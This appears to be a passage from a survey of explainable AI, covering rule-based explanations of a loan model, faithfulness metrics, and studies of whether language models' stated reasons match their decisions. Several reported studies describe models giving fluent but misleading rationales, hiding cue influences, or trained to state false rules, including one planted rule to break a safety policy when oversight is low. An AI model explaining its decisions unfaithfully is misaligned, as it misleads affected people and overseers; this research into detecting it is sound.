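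When there are only two rules, the lender can give both: without a guarantor, either high debt or insufficient income is enough for a refusal. Greco and colleagues note that the number of valid rules often grows exponentially, so a real lender usually can't list them all. It could still let the applicant choose the order in which rules are shown, state how many others apply, and always show any that involve a legally protected characteristic.

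## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

A lender that picks one rule from several should at least be able to show that the rule accurately describes its model. But for most models, nobody has a list of correct explanations to check the rule against.

### Why there is usually no answer key

A lender can check how well a model predicts defaults by waiting to see who defaults, but no later event reveals why the model refused someone. An experienced loan officer could write down good reasons for a refusal, but the model's decision may have depended on other factors. A faithful explanation has to give those factors, even if they are bad reasons for refusing a loan. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction between features that cause the true outcome and features that influence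 the model's prediction.

Researchers have therefore invented indirect measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a systematic review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), that counts more than 400 of them. The review also reports that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably.

### Precision on fresh cases

The most direct test of a rule is to run the model on cases that weren't used to find the rule and measure the rule's precision on them. New cases are needed because a search through thousands of candidate rules tends to select one that scored well partly by chance.

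*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) adds a second score, consistency, which is how often people who receive the same explanation also get the same decision. In one of its examples, 7,438 people in a census dataset met the conditions of an anchor for "low income", and the model predicted a low income for 95% of them. Anchors gave this rule as the explanation for only 2,364 people, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the rule's consistency was 1. A lender could achieve perfect consistency without explaining anything, by telling every refused applicant "we refuse everyone" and every approved applicant "we approve everyone". In the loan model, however, the rule "we refuse everyone" has a precision of only 0.56.

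Neither score can be measured if every explanation fits only one case. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5. Their estimator gives no credit for an explanation it can't compare with a second case. A method that explained film reviews by highlighting every word therefore scored 0, although by definition its true score is 1.

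Precision on fresh cases also misses exceptions that the sample doesn't contain. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, looked for exceptions by holding a rule's features fixed and searching for a change elsewhere that flips the decision. On census data, about 87% of anchors had an exception somewhere among the possible combinations. So did 97.4% of the rules from a method that checks only the cases in a database. (Such a search tries only some of the possible values, so when it finds no exception, that is still not a proof.)

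Precision also doesn't reveal idle conditions, because adding one to a perfect rule leaves its precision at 1. Geng and colleagues report that anchors almost always contained at least one idle condition. Precision has to be read together with coverage, too. In *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, Anchors had the widest coverage but the new method had higher precision, so we can't tell which is better from either measure alone.

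### Agreement of a surrogate

For a surrogate, the tester compares its outputs with the black box's on a set of nearby cases. If both give only decisions, the score is local fidelity (the share that match). If they give probabilities, Khadka and colleagues use

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

where f is the black box, g the surrogate and f̄ the black box's average output. Suppose the black box gives three applicants refusal probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the surrogate gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared distances from the average to 0.26, so R² is 0.92. A surrogate that always predicted the average would score 0.

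A faithfulness score depends on which cases are used to measure it. Khadka and colleagues tested each method on cases from that method's own sampling procedure, so a higher R² may only mean that the model was easier to approximate in that neighbourhood. A surrogate can also match the model's decisions without using the same factors. For example, the rule set that matched 96% of the loan model's decisions had no rule about a guarantor.

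### Deletion tests

Another approach removes features from the case and watches the model's score, s, for the decision it made, such as the probability of refusal. If R is the set of features that the explanation names, then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency scores are good because they mean that the named features were enough to support the decision. High comprehensiveness scores are good because they mean that the decision depended on those features. (Confusingly, Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" for average precision, where high is good.)

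In the loan model, s is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and "removing" a feature means switching it to its favourable value. The table gives scores for rules about the usual applicant, whose only strength is a steady job, and about a second applicant who has none of the four strengths.

| Applicant | Conditions for "refuse" | Precision | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
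|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job only | no guarantor | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady job only | high debt, no guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No strengths | high debt, no guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"No guarantor" gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness because adding a guarantor reverses the refusal. It gets the worst possible score for sufficiency because someone without a guarantor can still get a loan if everything else is favourable. The rule in the last row has the opposite problem. It guarantees the refusal, but fixing both the debt and the missing guarantor changes nothing because this applicant also lacks a job and sufficient income. A true explanation can therefore score low on comprehensiveness when the decision had several independent reasons.

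The scores also depend on what replaces a removed feature. If the tester replaced removed features with their unfavourable values, the model would still refuse both applicants, and every rule would score 0 on both measures. If the tester redrew the removed features at random, with all combinations equally likely, the average sufficiency score would be 1 minus the precision, or 0.25 for "no guarantor". A deletion score therefore means little unless the report also states the replacement method.

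### Stability under small changes

Stability tests don't require knowing the correct explanation. Khadka and colleagues add a little noise to a case, explain both versions, and use the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the most important features in the two explanations overlap.

Stability is useful to a lender that wants to treat similar applicants alike, but it is not evidence that an explanation is true. A method that cites the guarantor for every decision would score 1 for stability. Even a method that is always right can score 0. Suppose the usual applicant loses the steady job and is still refused. The method could give "high debt and no guarantor" as a sufficient reason before the change and "insufficient income and no steady job" afterwards. Both rules are provably correct, but they have no feature in common.

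### Models with a known rule

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by choosing the rule themselves, for example by generating data from it and training a model on the data. However, the model may learn something else. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a neural network whose behaviour doesn't match the importance scores built into its training data. An explanation that described this network correctly would get a lower score because it didn't match them.

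It is safer to use the rule itself as the model. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments of this kind by Guidotti, in which rule explainers failed to recover all the features in the true conditions as the number of features grew. A rule could agree closely with the model and still be wrong. Even with this approach, the list of correct rules can be incomplete. If it contained only "high debt and no guarantor" for the loan applicant, a method that returned "insufficient income and no guarantor" would get half the score for an equally good reason.

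Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead derive the true importance of each feature from the trained model. Their tabular data have three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They define a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. They then measure how much each method's importance scores overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The gradient scored 0.98, LORE 0.78, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

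The gradient's win is hardly surprising, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. SHAP compares the case with a distant baseline, which is a different question. LORE's second place says little about its rules, because the researchers first converted its output into importance scores. (Guidotti, who developed LORE, is one of them.)

Converting a rule into importance scores can distort it badly. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) converts an anchor by scoring each condition with the share of the dataset that fails it. If 90% of applicants have no guarantor and 30% have high debt, the no-guarantor condition gets 0.1 and the high-debt condition gets 0.7. But the rule needs both conditions equally, so the scores only show which one is rarer.

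### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures can reverse each other's rankings, using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a measure for feature attributions called infidelity. Infidelity alters the case many times, uses the attribution's weights to predict each change in the model's score, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

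Their example is an artificial model with four features that gives the case a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The two deletion tests use the explanation's top two features as the set R.

| Weights for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
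| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20. This can happen because the features interact. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score, all three measures would rank the first explanation highest.

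Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure as three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They fit eight published measures into this scheme. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, with the named features removed, and judges it by the drop in the model's score. Infidelity uses many comparisons and averages the squared errors. Precision isn't among the eight, but it seems to fit as well. Its comparisons are cases that meet the rule, each counts as 1 if the decision is the same and 0 if not, and precision is the average.

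They conclude that the measures capture different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well, because a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that these features were enough for the decision or that the decision would have changed without them. Somebody has to choose a meaning and justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

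To show how such a justification might work, they examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons given in refusal notices, which US law requires. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It calculates the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors using Shapley values, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

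Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for using a reference applicant near the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues do not find good grounds for that choice.

The division of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either omitted factor alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record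 of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what each would change alone does not work in every case. When either of two weaknesses is enough for a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. For example, with no guarantor, the loan applicant would still be refused after improving only debt or only income. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement, and conclude that the bank would have to justify using shares of a joint effect to decide which reasons people hear.

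### Scoring an explanation by the predictor it induces

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that a description of how a model uses its features should let someone predict the model's output. Forward simulation tests whether people can do this, while Selbæk and Hammer use a fixed formula in place of the person.

For each feature, Selbæk and Hammer draw a curve that shows the explanation's estimate of the feature's effect at each value. Two of the four methods they test already produce curves. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value for every case, and accumulated local effects add up the results of small changes among similar cases. For the other two, SHAP and LIME, they average the attributions of cases with similar feature values. To predict a new case, they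 read one number off each curve and add the numbers to a constant. They don't fit any weights, because a flexible model could learn things that weren't in the explanation.

The tests covered 13 real datasets and 9 artificial designs, with four types of black box. On unseen real cases, the predictors built from SHAP reproduced the black box's output with an average R² of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. The order depends on the data. When features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves provably gives the best possible additive summary, and SHAP did slightly worse on all five such designs. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

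They also measured how well the predictors recovered the true outcomes, using AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two borrowers who default have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who repay have 0.5 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

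| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Readable additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results favour explaining a black box over following Rudin's advice to use a readable model, because the black box is more accurate and its explanations convey almost as much as the readable model does. That seems too generous, because the readable model's curves are the whole model, whereas SHAP's curves leave about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output unexplained. A lender who chose the black box would accept that gap for a gain of 0.017 in AUC.

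The test has a more basic limit for rules, because only additive explanations can score well on it. With all 16 combinations equally likely, the best additive summary of the loan model starts at 0.44, adds 0.19 for each strength and subtracts 0.19 for each weakness. This summary has an R² of 0.57. It gives 0.44 both to someone whose only strengths are a sufficient income and a steady job and to someone whose only strengths are a steady job and a guarantor, but the model refuses the first and approves the second. The four refusal rules from the loan formula get every decision right, but converting them into curves would lose that advantage.

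The score also does not measure whether a person could understand the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a method spreading its information over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice.

Their most transferable idea is to test the measures themselves by deliberately damaging explanations, either adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and checking whether each measure gives the intact version a better score. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established alternative, did so 98% of the time. Infidelity worked well when the damage was noise, but it gave the shuffled version the better score in about two thirds of cases. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few features were right only about a third of the time, because noise tends to make one feature stand out. Similarly, a rule should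 not be rated as more faithful just because it is short.

### What a report on a rule explainer should disclose

A developer who publishes scores for a rule explainer should first state whether its rules are meant to give conditions that guarantee the decision, conditions that usually lead to it, or conditions that would reverse it if changed. The measure has to match that purpose. The developer should also report where the test cases came from, whether the search for rules had already used them, and what replaced any features removed in the test. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high incomes. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other, so a lender can't assume that a published ranking holds for its own applicants.

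Average precision is not enough either. An average of 0.95 is what results if every rule is right 95% of the time, but also if nine rules in ten are perfect and the tenth is right half the time. The report should show how precision varies between rules, how many fresh cases stand behind each figure, and how many rules had too few cases to test. It should give the rules' length and coverage, and the share of decisions for which the method found no rule. (*Unifying VXAI* uses "coverage" for whether every decision gets an explanation, so the term needs a definition.)

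A damage test takes little work, and its results would fit on the same page. Replacing "no guarantor" with "steady job" in the loan applicant's two-condition rule lowers the rule's precision from 1 to 0.5. If the developer's preferred measure gives the damaged rules the same scores as the originals, those scores are not evidence that the original rules are faithful.

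## When a language model explains its own decision

The loan model reads four entries on a form. A lender could instead give the applicant's letter to a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, and ask whether to grant the loan. The language model can also write a reason for its decision.

A letter has no fixed list of features. The lender can treat every word as a feature, or every sentence, or every fact, and the applicant may mention the missing guarantor twice or not at all. The decision can also be affected by something nobody thought of as a feature, such as a forwarded note in which a branch manager predicts approval. There are also far more nearby cases. The loan model has 16 possible applications, but a 100-word letter with two suitable substitutes for each word has 3¹⁰⁰ versions, a number with 48 digits. Language models usually choose their words partly at random,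 so the same letter can get different decisions, and even the best rule may have a precision below 1.

A rule for such a decision can come from three sources. The model can state a reason when asked. An investigator can vary the letter, record the decisions and infer a rule, much as Anchors does. Someone with access to the network can try to read a rule from its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing the letter. An applicant can usually get only the stated reason.

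### Why a fluent reason proves little

Language models learn from human-written text, which includes many sensible reasons for refusing loans, so a model can give a plausible reason whatever led to the refusal. MYCIN printed the rules it ran on, but a language model's stated reason need not match the computation behind its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself may change how it decides. If a lender asks for reasons only after a complaint, the explanation may therefore describe a different decision process from the one that led to the refusal.

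Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, show that a model can be very poor at predicting what influences its answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions ending in a line such as "Hint: A", worded so that it changed the model's answer about half the time. When they asked the model what it would answer without the hint, it predicted a different answer in only 8.6% of cases.

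### Predicting the model with and without its explanation

Stated reasons can still be informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by counterfactual simulation, with language models as the observers. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer sees the question, the answer and a related question in which at most two features differ, such as the patient's age. It predicts the model's answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain,

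NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This score is the share of the possible improvement in the observer's predictions that the explanation provides. At 100%, the observer always predicts correctly. Below 0, the explanation makes the observer's predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Newer generations have since replaced these models. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of related questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. For most pairs, they took the second question from a real record to avoid impossible combinations of features. They averaged the results over five observers.

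Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The average NSG over all models was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle, it would have gone straight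 on both times, but its choices fit a rule of sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

The wider results give little support to the idea that models hide their biases, though such cases suggest it. On the income data, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features. Randomness was a smaller factor. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the explanations reached only 35.6%.

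A low NSG doesn't always mean that an explanation is false, as the loan model shows. Our applicant has a steady job and nothing else, and ten other combinations of features differ from this one in one or two features. The model refuses six of the ten, so an observer who always predicts refusal is right 6 times. If the observer is told "refused because debt is high and there is no guarantor", and predicts refusal when both conditions hold and approval otherwise, the observer is right 7 times, an NSG of 25%. If the stated reason is only "there is no guarantor", the observer is right 8 times, an NSG of 50%. The shorter rule has exceptions and the longer one is proved, but the shorter rule scores higher because the observer also uses the rules to predict approvals.

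### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

An explanation could help an observer just by supplying general knowledge about heart disease or income. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family explained | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
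|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues stress that a model's own explanations were better than the replacements in every family, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements retained between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so the observers could have learned most of the same things from another model that knew the answer and wrote a sensible justification for it.

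Observers can also do well without using explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that text classifiers would give, such as "surgeon" or "dentist" for a short biography. Each classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers who saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%. They must have predicted the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes, without learning anything about it. Explanations raised the scores of three of the four observers slightly.

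Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a new problem, because the best-scoring explanation merely revealed which name belonged to which label and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Mayne and colleagues used a different test. They left the answers' names visible and subtracted the observer's accuracy without an explanation from its accuracy with one, so an observer that ignored explanations would have lowered their scores. Still, a small gain in such a test may reflect the observer's habits more than the explanation's quality.

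### Stated reasons compared with feature attributions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same kind of test to compare a model's own reasons with feature attributions put into words. Three older open models answered questions about a passage of text. For the attributions, a program altered parts of the passage to find which parts influenced the answer most, then inserted those parts into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on…". GPT-5-mini, as the observer, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

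| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence plus influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

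When a language model rewrote the attribution as fluent prose, the attribution lost most of its value, perhaps because the shorter version left out details that the observer could use. Reasons given after the answer, the kind a refused applicant would normally get, helped much less than simply quoting the most influential sentence.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but part of its lead may come from revealing answers to the follow-up questions. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office. Llama's reasoning also improved the observer's predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage that helped predict any of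 the models.

### Planting a rule to see who can find it

None of these tests can check an explanation against the true rule, because nobody knows the rule that GPT-5.2 follows. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training language models on known rules. They made 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, and taught each a decision tree that used one to four of ten fields. The decisions were whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. In the policy scenario, the rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

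A third of the models learned only to decide. Another third also learned to give the true rule as their reason, and the rest learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields. Two other language models served as the investigator. The investigator saw ten random cases with a model's decisions, wrote down a rule and used it to predict the decisions on 90 more. The table shows how often these predictions were right, depending on what else the investigator received.

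| Additional information | No rationales | Faithful rationales | Unfaithful rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

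The last five rows show internal methods. Relevance patching refines the gradient method. A logit lens translates the network's intermediate activity into words. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into features that people can try to interpret, and circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so small differences mean little.

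When a model explained itself honestly, asking for its reasons worked at least as well as any method of examining its internals. When it gave no reasons or false ones, relevance patching raised the investigator's score by about four or five points over seeing the ten decisions alone, while the last three methods in the table gave no reliable improvement. False reasons lowered the investigator's score by only about two points, probably because the ten observed decisions often contradicted them.

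Zhong and colleagues traced the difference between the internal methods to what their scores depend on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation was explained by which field was being scored, regardless of the rule. An investigator who sees a high logit lens score for "risk" may therefore learn only that the form has an entry for risk.

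Simple querying did better when the investigator knew what kind of rule to look for. A program without a language model collected decision trees that fitted the ten observed decisions and used their votes to predict new ones. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without rationales and 78.5% for models with false rationales, where it almost matched relevance patching. As in the audits of linear models and trees, knowing the model's general form helped about as much as a good explanation.

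Ten random cases are very few, however, since a lender can query its own model thousands of times. The advantage of relevance patching was about ten points with three cases and shrank as the number of cases grew. No approach worked well on more complex rules. With four fields in the rule, even relevance patching led to only 60.8% correct predictions, while always guessing the more common decision could reach up to 60%. An AI research agent then made 78 attempts over about 25 hours to improve the internal methods and gained only one or two points.

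The lender should treat the stated reason as a candidate rule and test it. If the stated reason is high debt and a missing guarantor, the lender can submit other letters with both weaknesses to measure the rule's precision. It can also add a guarantor to the original letter and see whether the decision changes.

### Training models to report what sways them

Models can report some of their own decision rules that nobody has described to them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. For "Macbeth", for example, the models chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and trained the models only on the resulting choices. The models could not guess the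 weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues then used the models' choices to estimate the weights they had applied, and separately asked the models to state those weights. The correlation between used and stated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After the researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Training also improved GPT-4o's reports of preferences that the researchers had not planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. The best correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

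These weights describe how a model makes a type of decision, so they are closer to a global explanation than to a reason for one refusal. A model could correctly report that it gives debt a large weight and still be wrong about why it refused this applicant. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have learned a description of their preferences along with the preferences themselves, and may repeat it when asked without inspecting anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some other apparent evidence of introspection has a simpler explanation. In one earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the input did equally well.

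Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on individual decisions, to predict what the original would answer without the hint. Training raised the share of exactly right predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, was right about Qwen only 58.1% of the time. This gap is better evidence of self-knowledge than the small differences between model families, but the trained copy predicts the original model's answers, and its own decisions may have changed during training.

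A language model that can recognise an influence on its answer may still not mention it when explaining that answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions to see whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a description of someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report suggests that the person might want the credit, rather than simply being helpful. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B learned from labelled examples to recognise when an insertion had changed their answer, but were still poor at mentioning it in their explanations.

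Cheah and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for mentioning the inserted words if they had changed its answer and for leaving them out if they had not. The correlation between the words' influence and their mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a type of question not in the training data. However, in Llama, training on random words carried over only slightly to insertions of the user's opinion, and in Qwen it did not carry over at all.

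Larger models have a similar limitation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained gpt-oss-120b to write reasoning from which an observer could predict its answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The training rewarded reasoning that revealed the cue's influence, but did not discourage the model from following the cue. An observer's score for detecting that influence rose by 35 points, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. On ordinary related questions, the observer's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training seems to have taught the model to disclose one kind of influence more than to explain itself faithfully in general. A lender that trained its model to disclose the influence of the branch manager's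 note could not assume that it would also disclose a bias against certain postcodes.

Researchers are also working on having models state the rules behind their own decisions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour. One of its examples is the rule "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This would be a poor policy, but if the model stated it accurately, a developer could see exactly where the model refuses too much or too little.

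### Reading rules from attention

A rule taken directly from the network would not depend on the model's account of itself. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They studied attention, the part of the network that lets it use earlier words when processing the current one. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each attention unit into features, then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active.

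Friedman and colleagues found three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" somewhere after "If". An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain word is present. For example, one feature responds to the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. Absence rules are easy to miss when researchers look only at texts that activate the feature, because the suppressing word seldom appears in them. When Friedman and colleagues inserted suppressing words into other texts, the features' activity fell, which confirmed the rules' effect.

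About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though the rules worked less well in the network's higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. A hundred rules are far more than a person can keep in mind, and a decision about a loan would depend on many features across many layers. Friedman and colleagues describe their work as a step towards understanding a whole model, and leave open how to combine the rules for single features into a rule for a decision.

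## Whether people can use the explanations they receive

A rule can describe a model perfectly and still be useless to the person who reads it. An applicant who receives the rule in a letter may misread it, forget it or throw the letter away. A language model simulating an observer does none of these things, so researchers also run experiments with people.

These experiments measure different effects of explanations. An explanation may help a person predict the model, make better decisions with its advice or notice more of its mistakes, or it may only make them trust the model more. Studies often treat one of these effects as evidence of another, which is risky. For example, a loan officer who trusts a model more will also accept more of its mistakes.

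### Predicting the model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students looked at ten of a model's decisions, then predicted ten new ones. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, either an anchor or LIME's weights, and once more after seeing a second. The models predicted income and reoffending. The students also predicted a third model's answers to questions about two photographs, before and after a single explanation. They were asked to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

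The table gives the results after one explanation. Its fifth column is the product of the third and fourth, and estimates how many of all the questions the students got right.

| Task | Explanation | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all questions | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 80% | 55% | 44% | 30 |
| Income | LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 29 |
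| Income | anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13 |
| Reoffending | none | 64% | 83% | 53% | 36 |
| Reoffending | LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 25 |
| Reoffending | anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14 |
| Photograph 1 | none | 40% | 62% | 24% | 19 |
| Photograph 1 | LIME | 72% | 58% | 41% | 9 |
| Photograph 1 | anchor | 32% | 93% | 30% | 5 |
| Photograph 2 | none | 31% | 68% | 21% | 14 |
| Photograph 2 | LIME | 54% | 76% | 41% | 11 |
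| Photograph 2 | anchor | 27% | 99% | 27% | 4 |

Students with an anchor were nearly always right when they answered, and they answered faster. They also answered far fewer questions than students with LIME, who got more right overall on every task. On reoffending, students with an anchor got fewer than half as many right as they would have with no explanation at all. This is how anchors are supposed to work, because the students recognised the cases that the rules didn't cover. Whether it is an advantage depends on what a wrong prediction costs. (With two explanations the picture was less clear. On income, students with anchors were right 87% of the time when they answered, and those with LIME 90%.)

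A test that requires an answer to every question would tend to favour LIME, because people with an anchor would have to guess wherever the rule doesn't apply. This may partly explain why later results differ. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, contrast the anchors study with a broader comparison by Hase and Bansal (2020), in which LIME helped people predict a model more than rules did.

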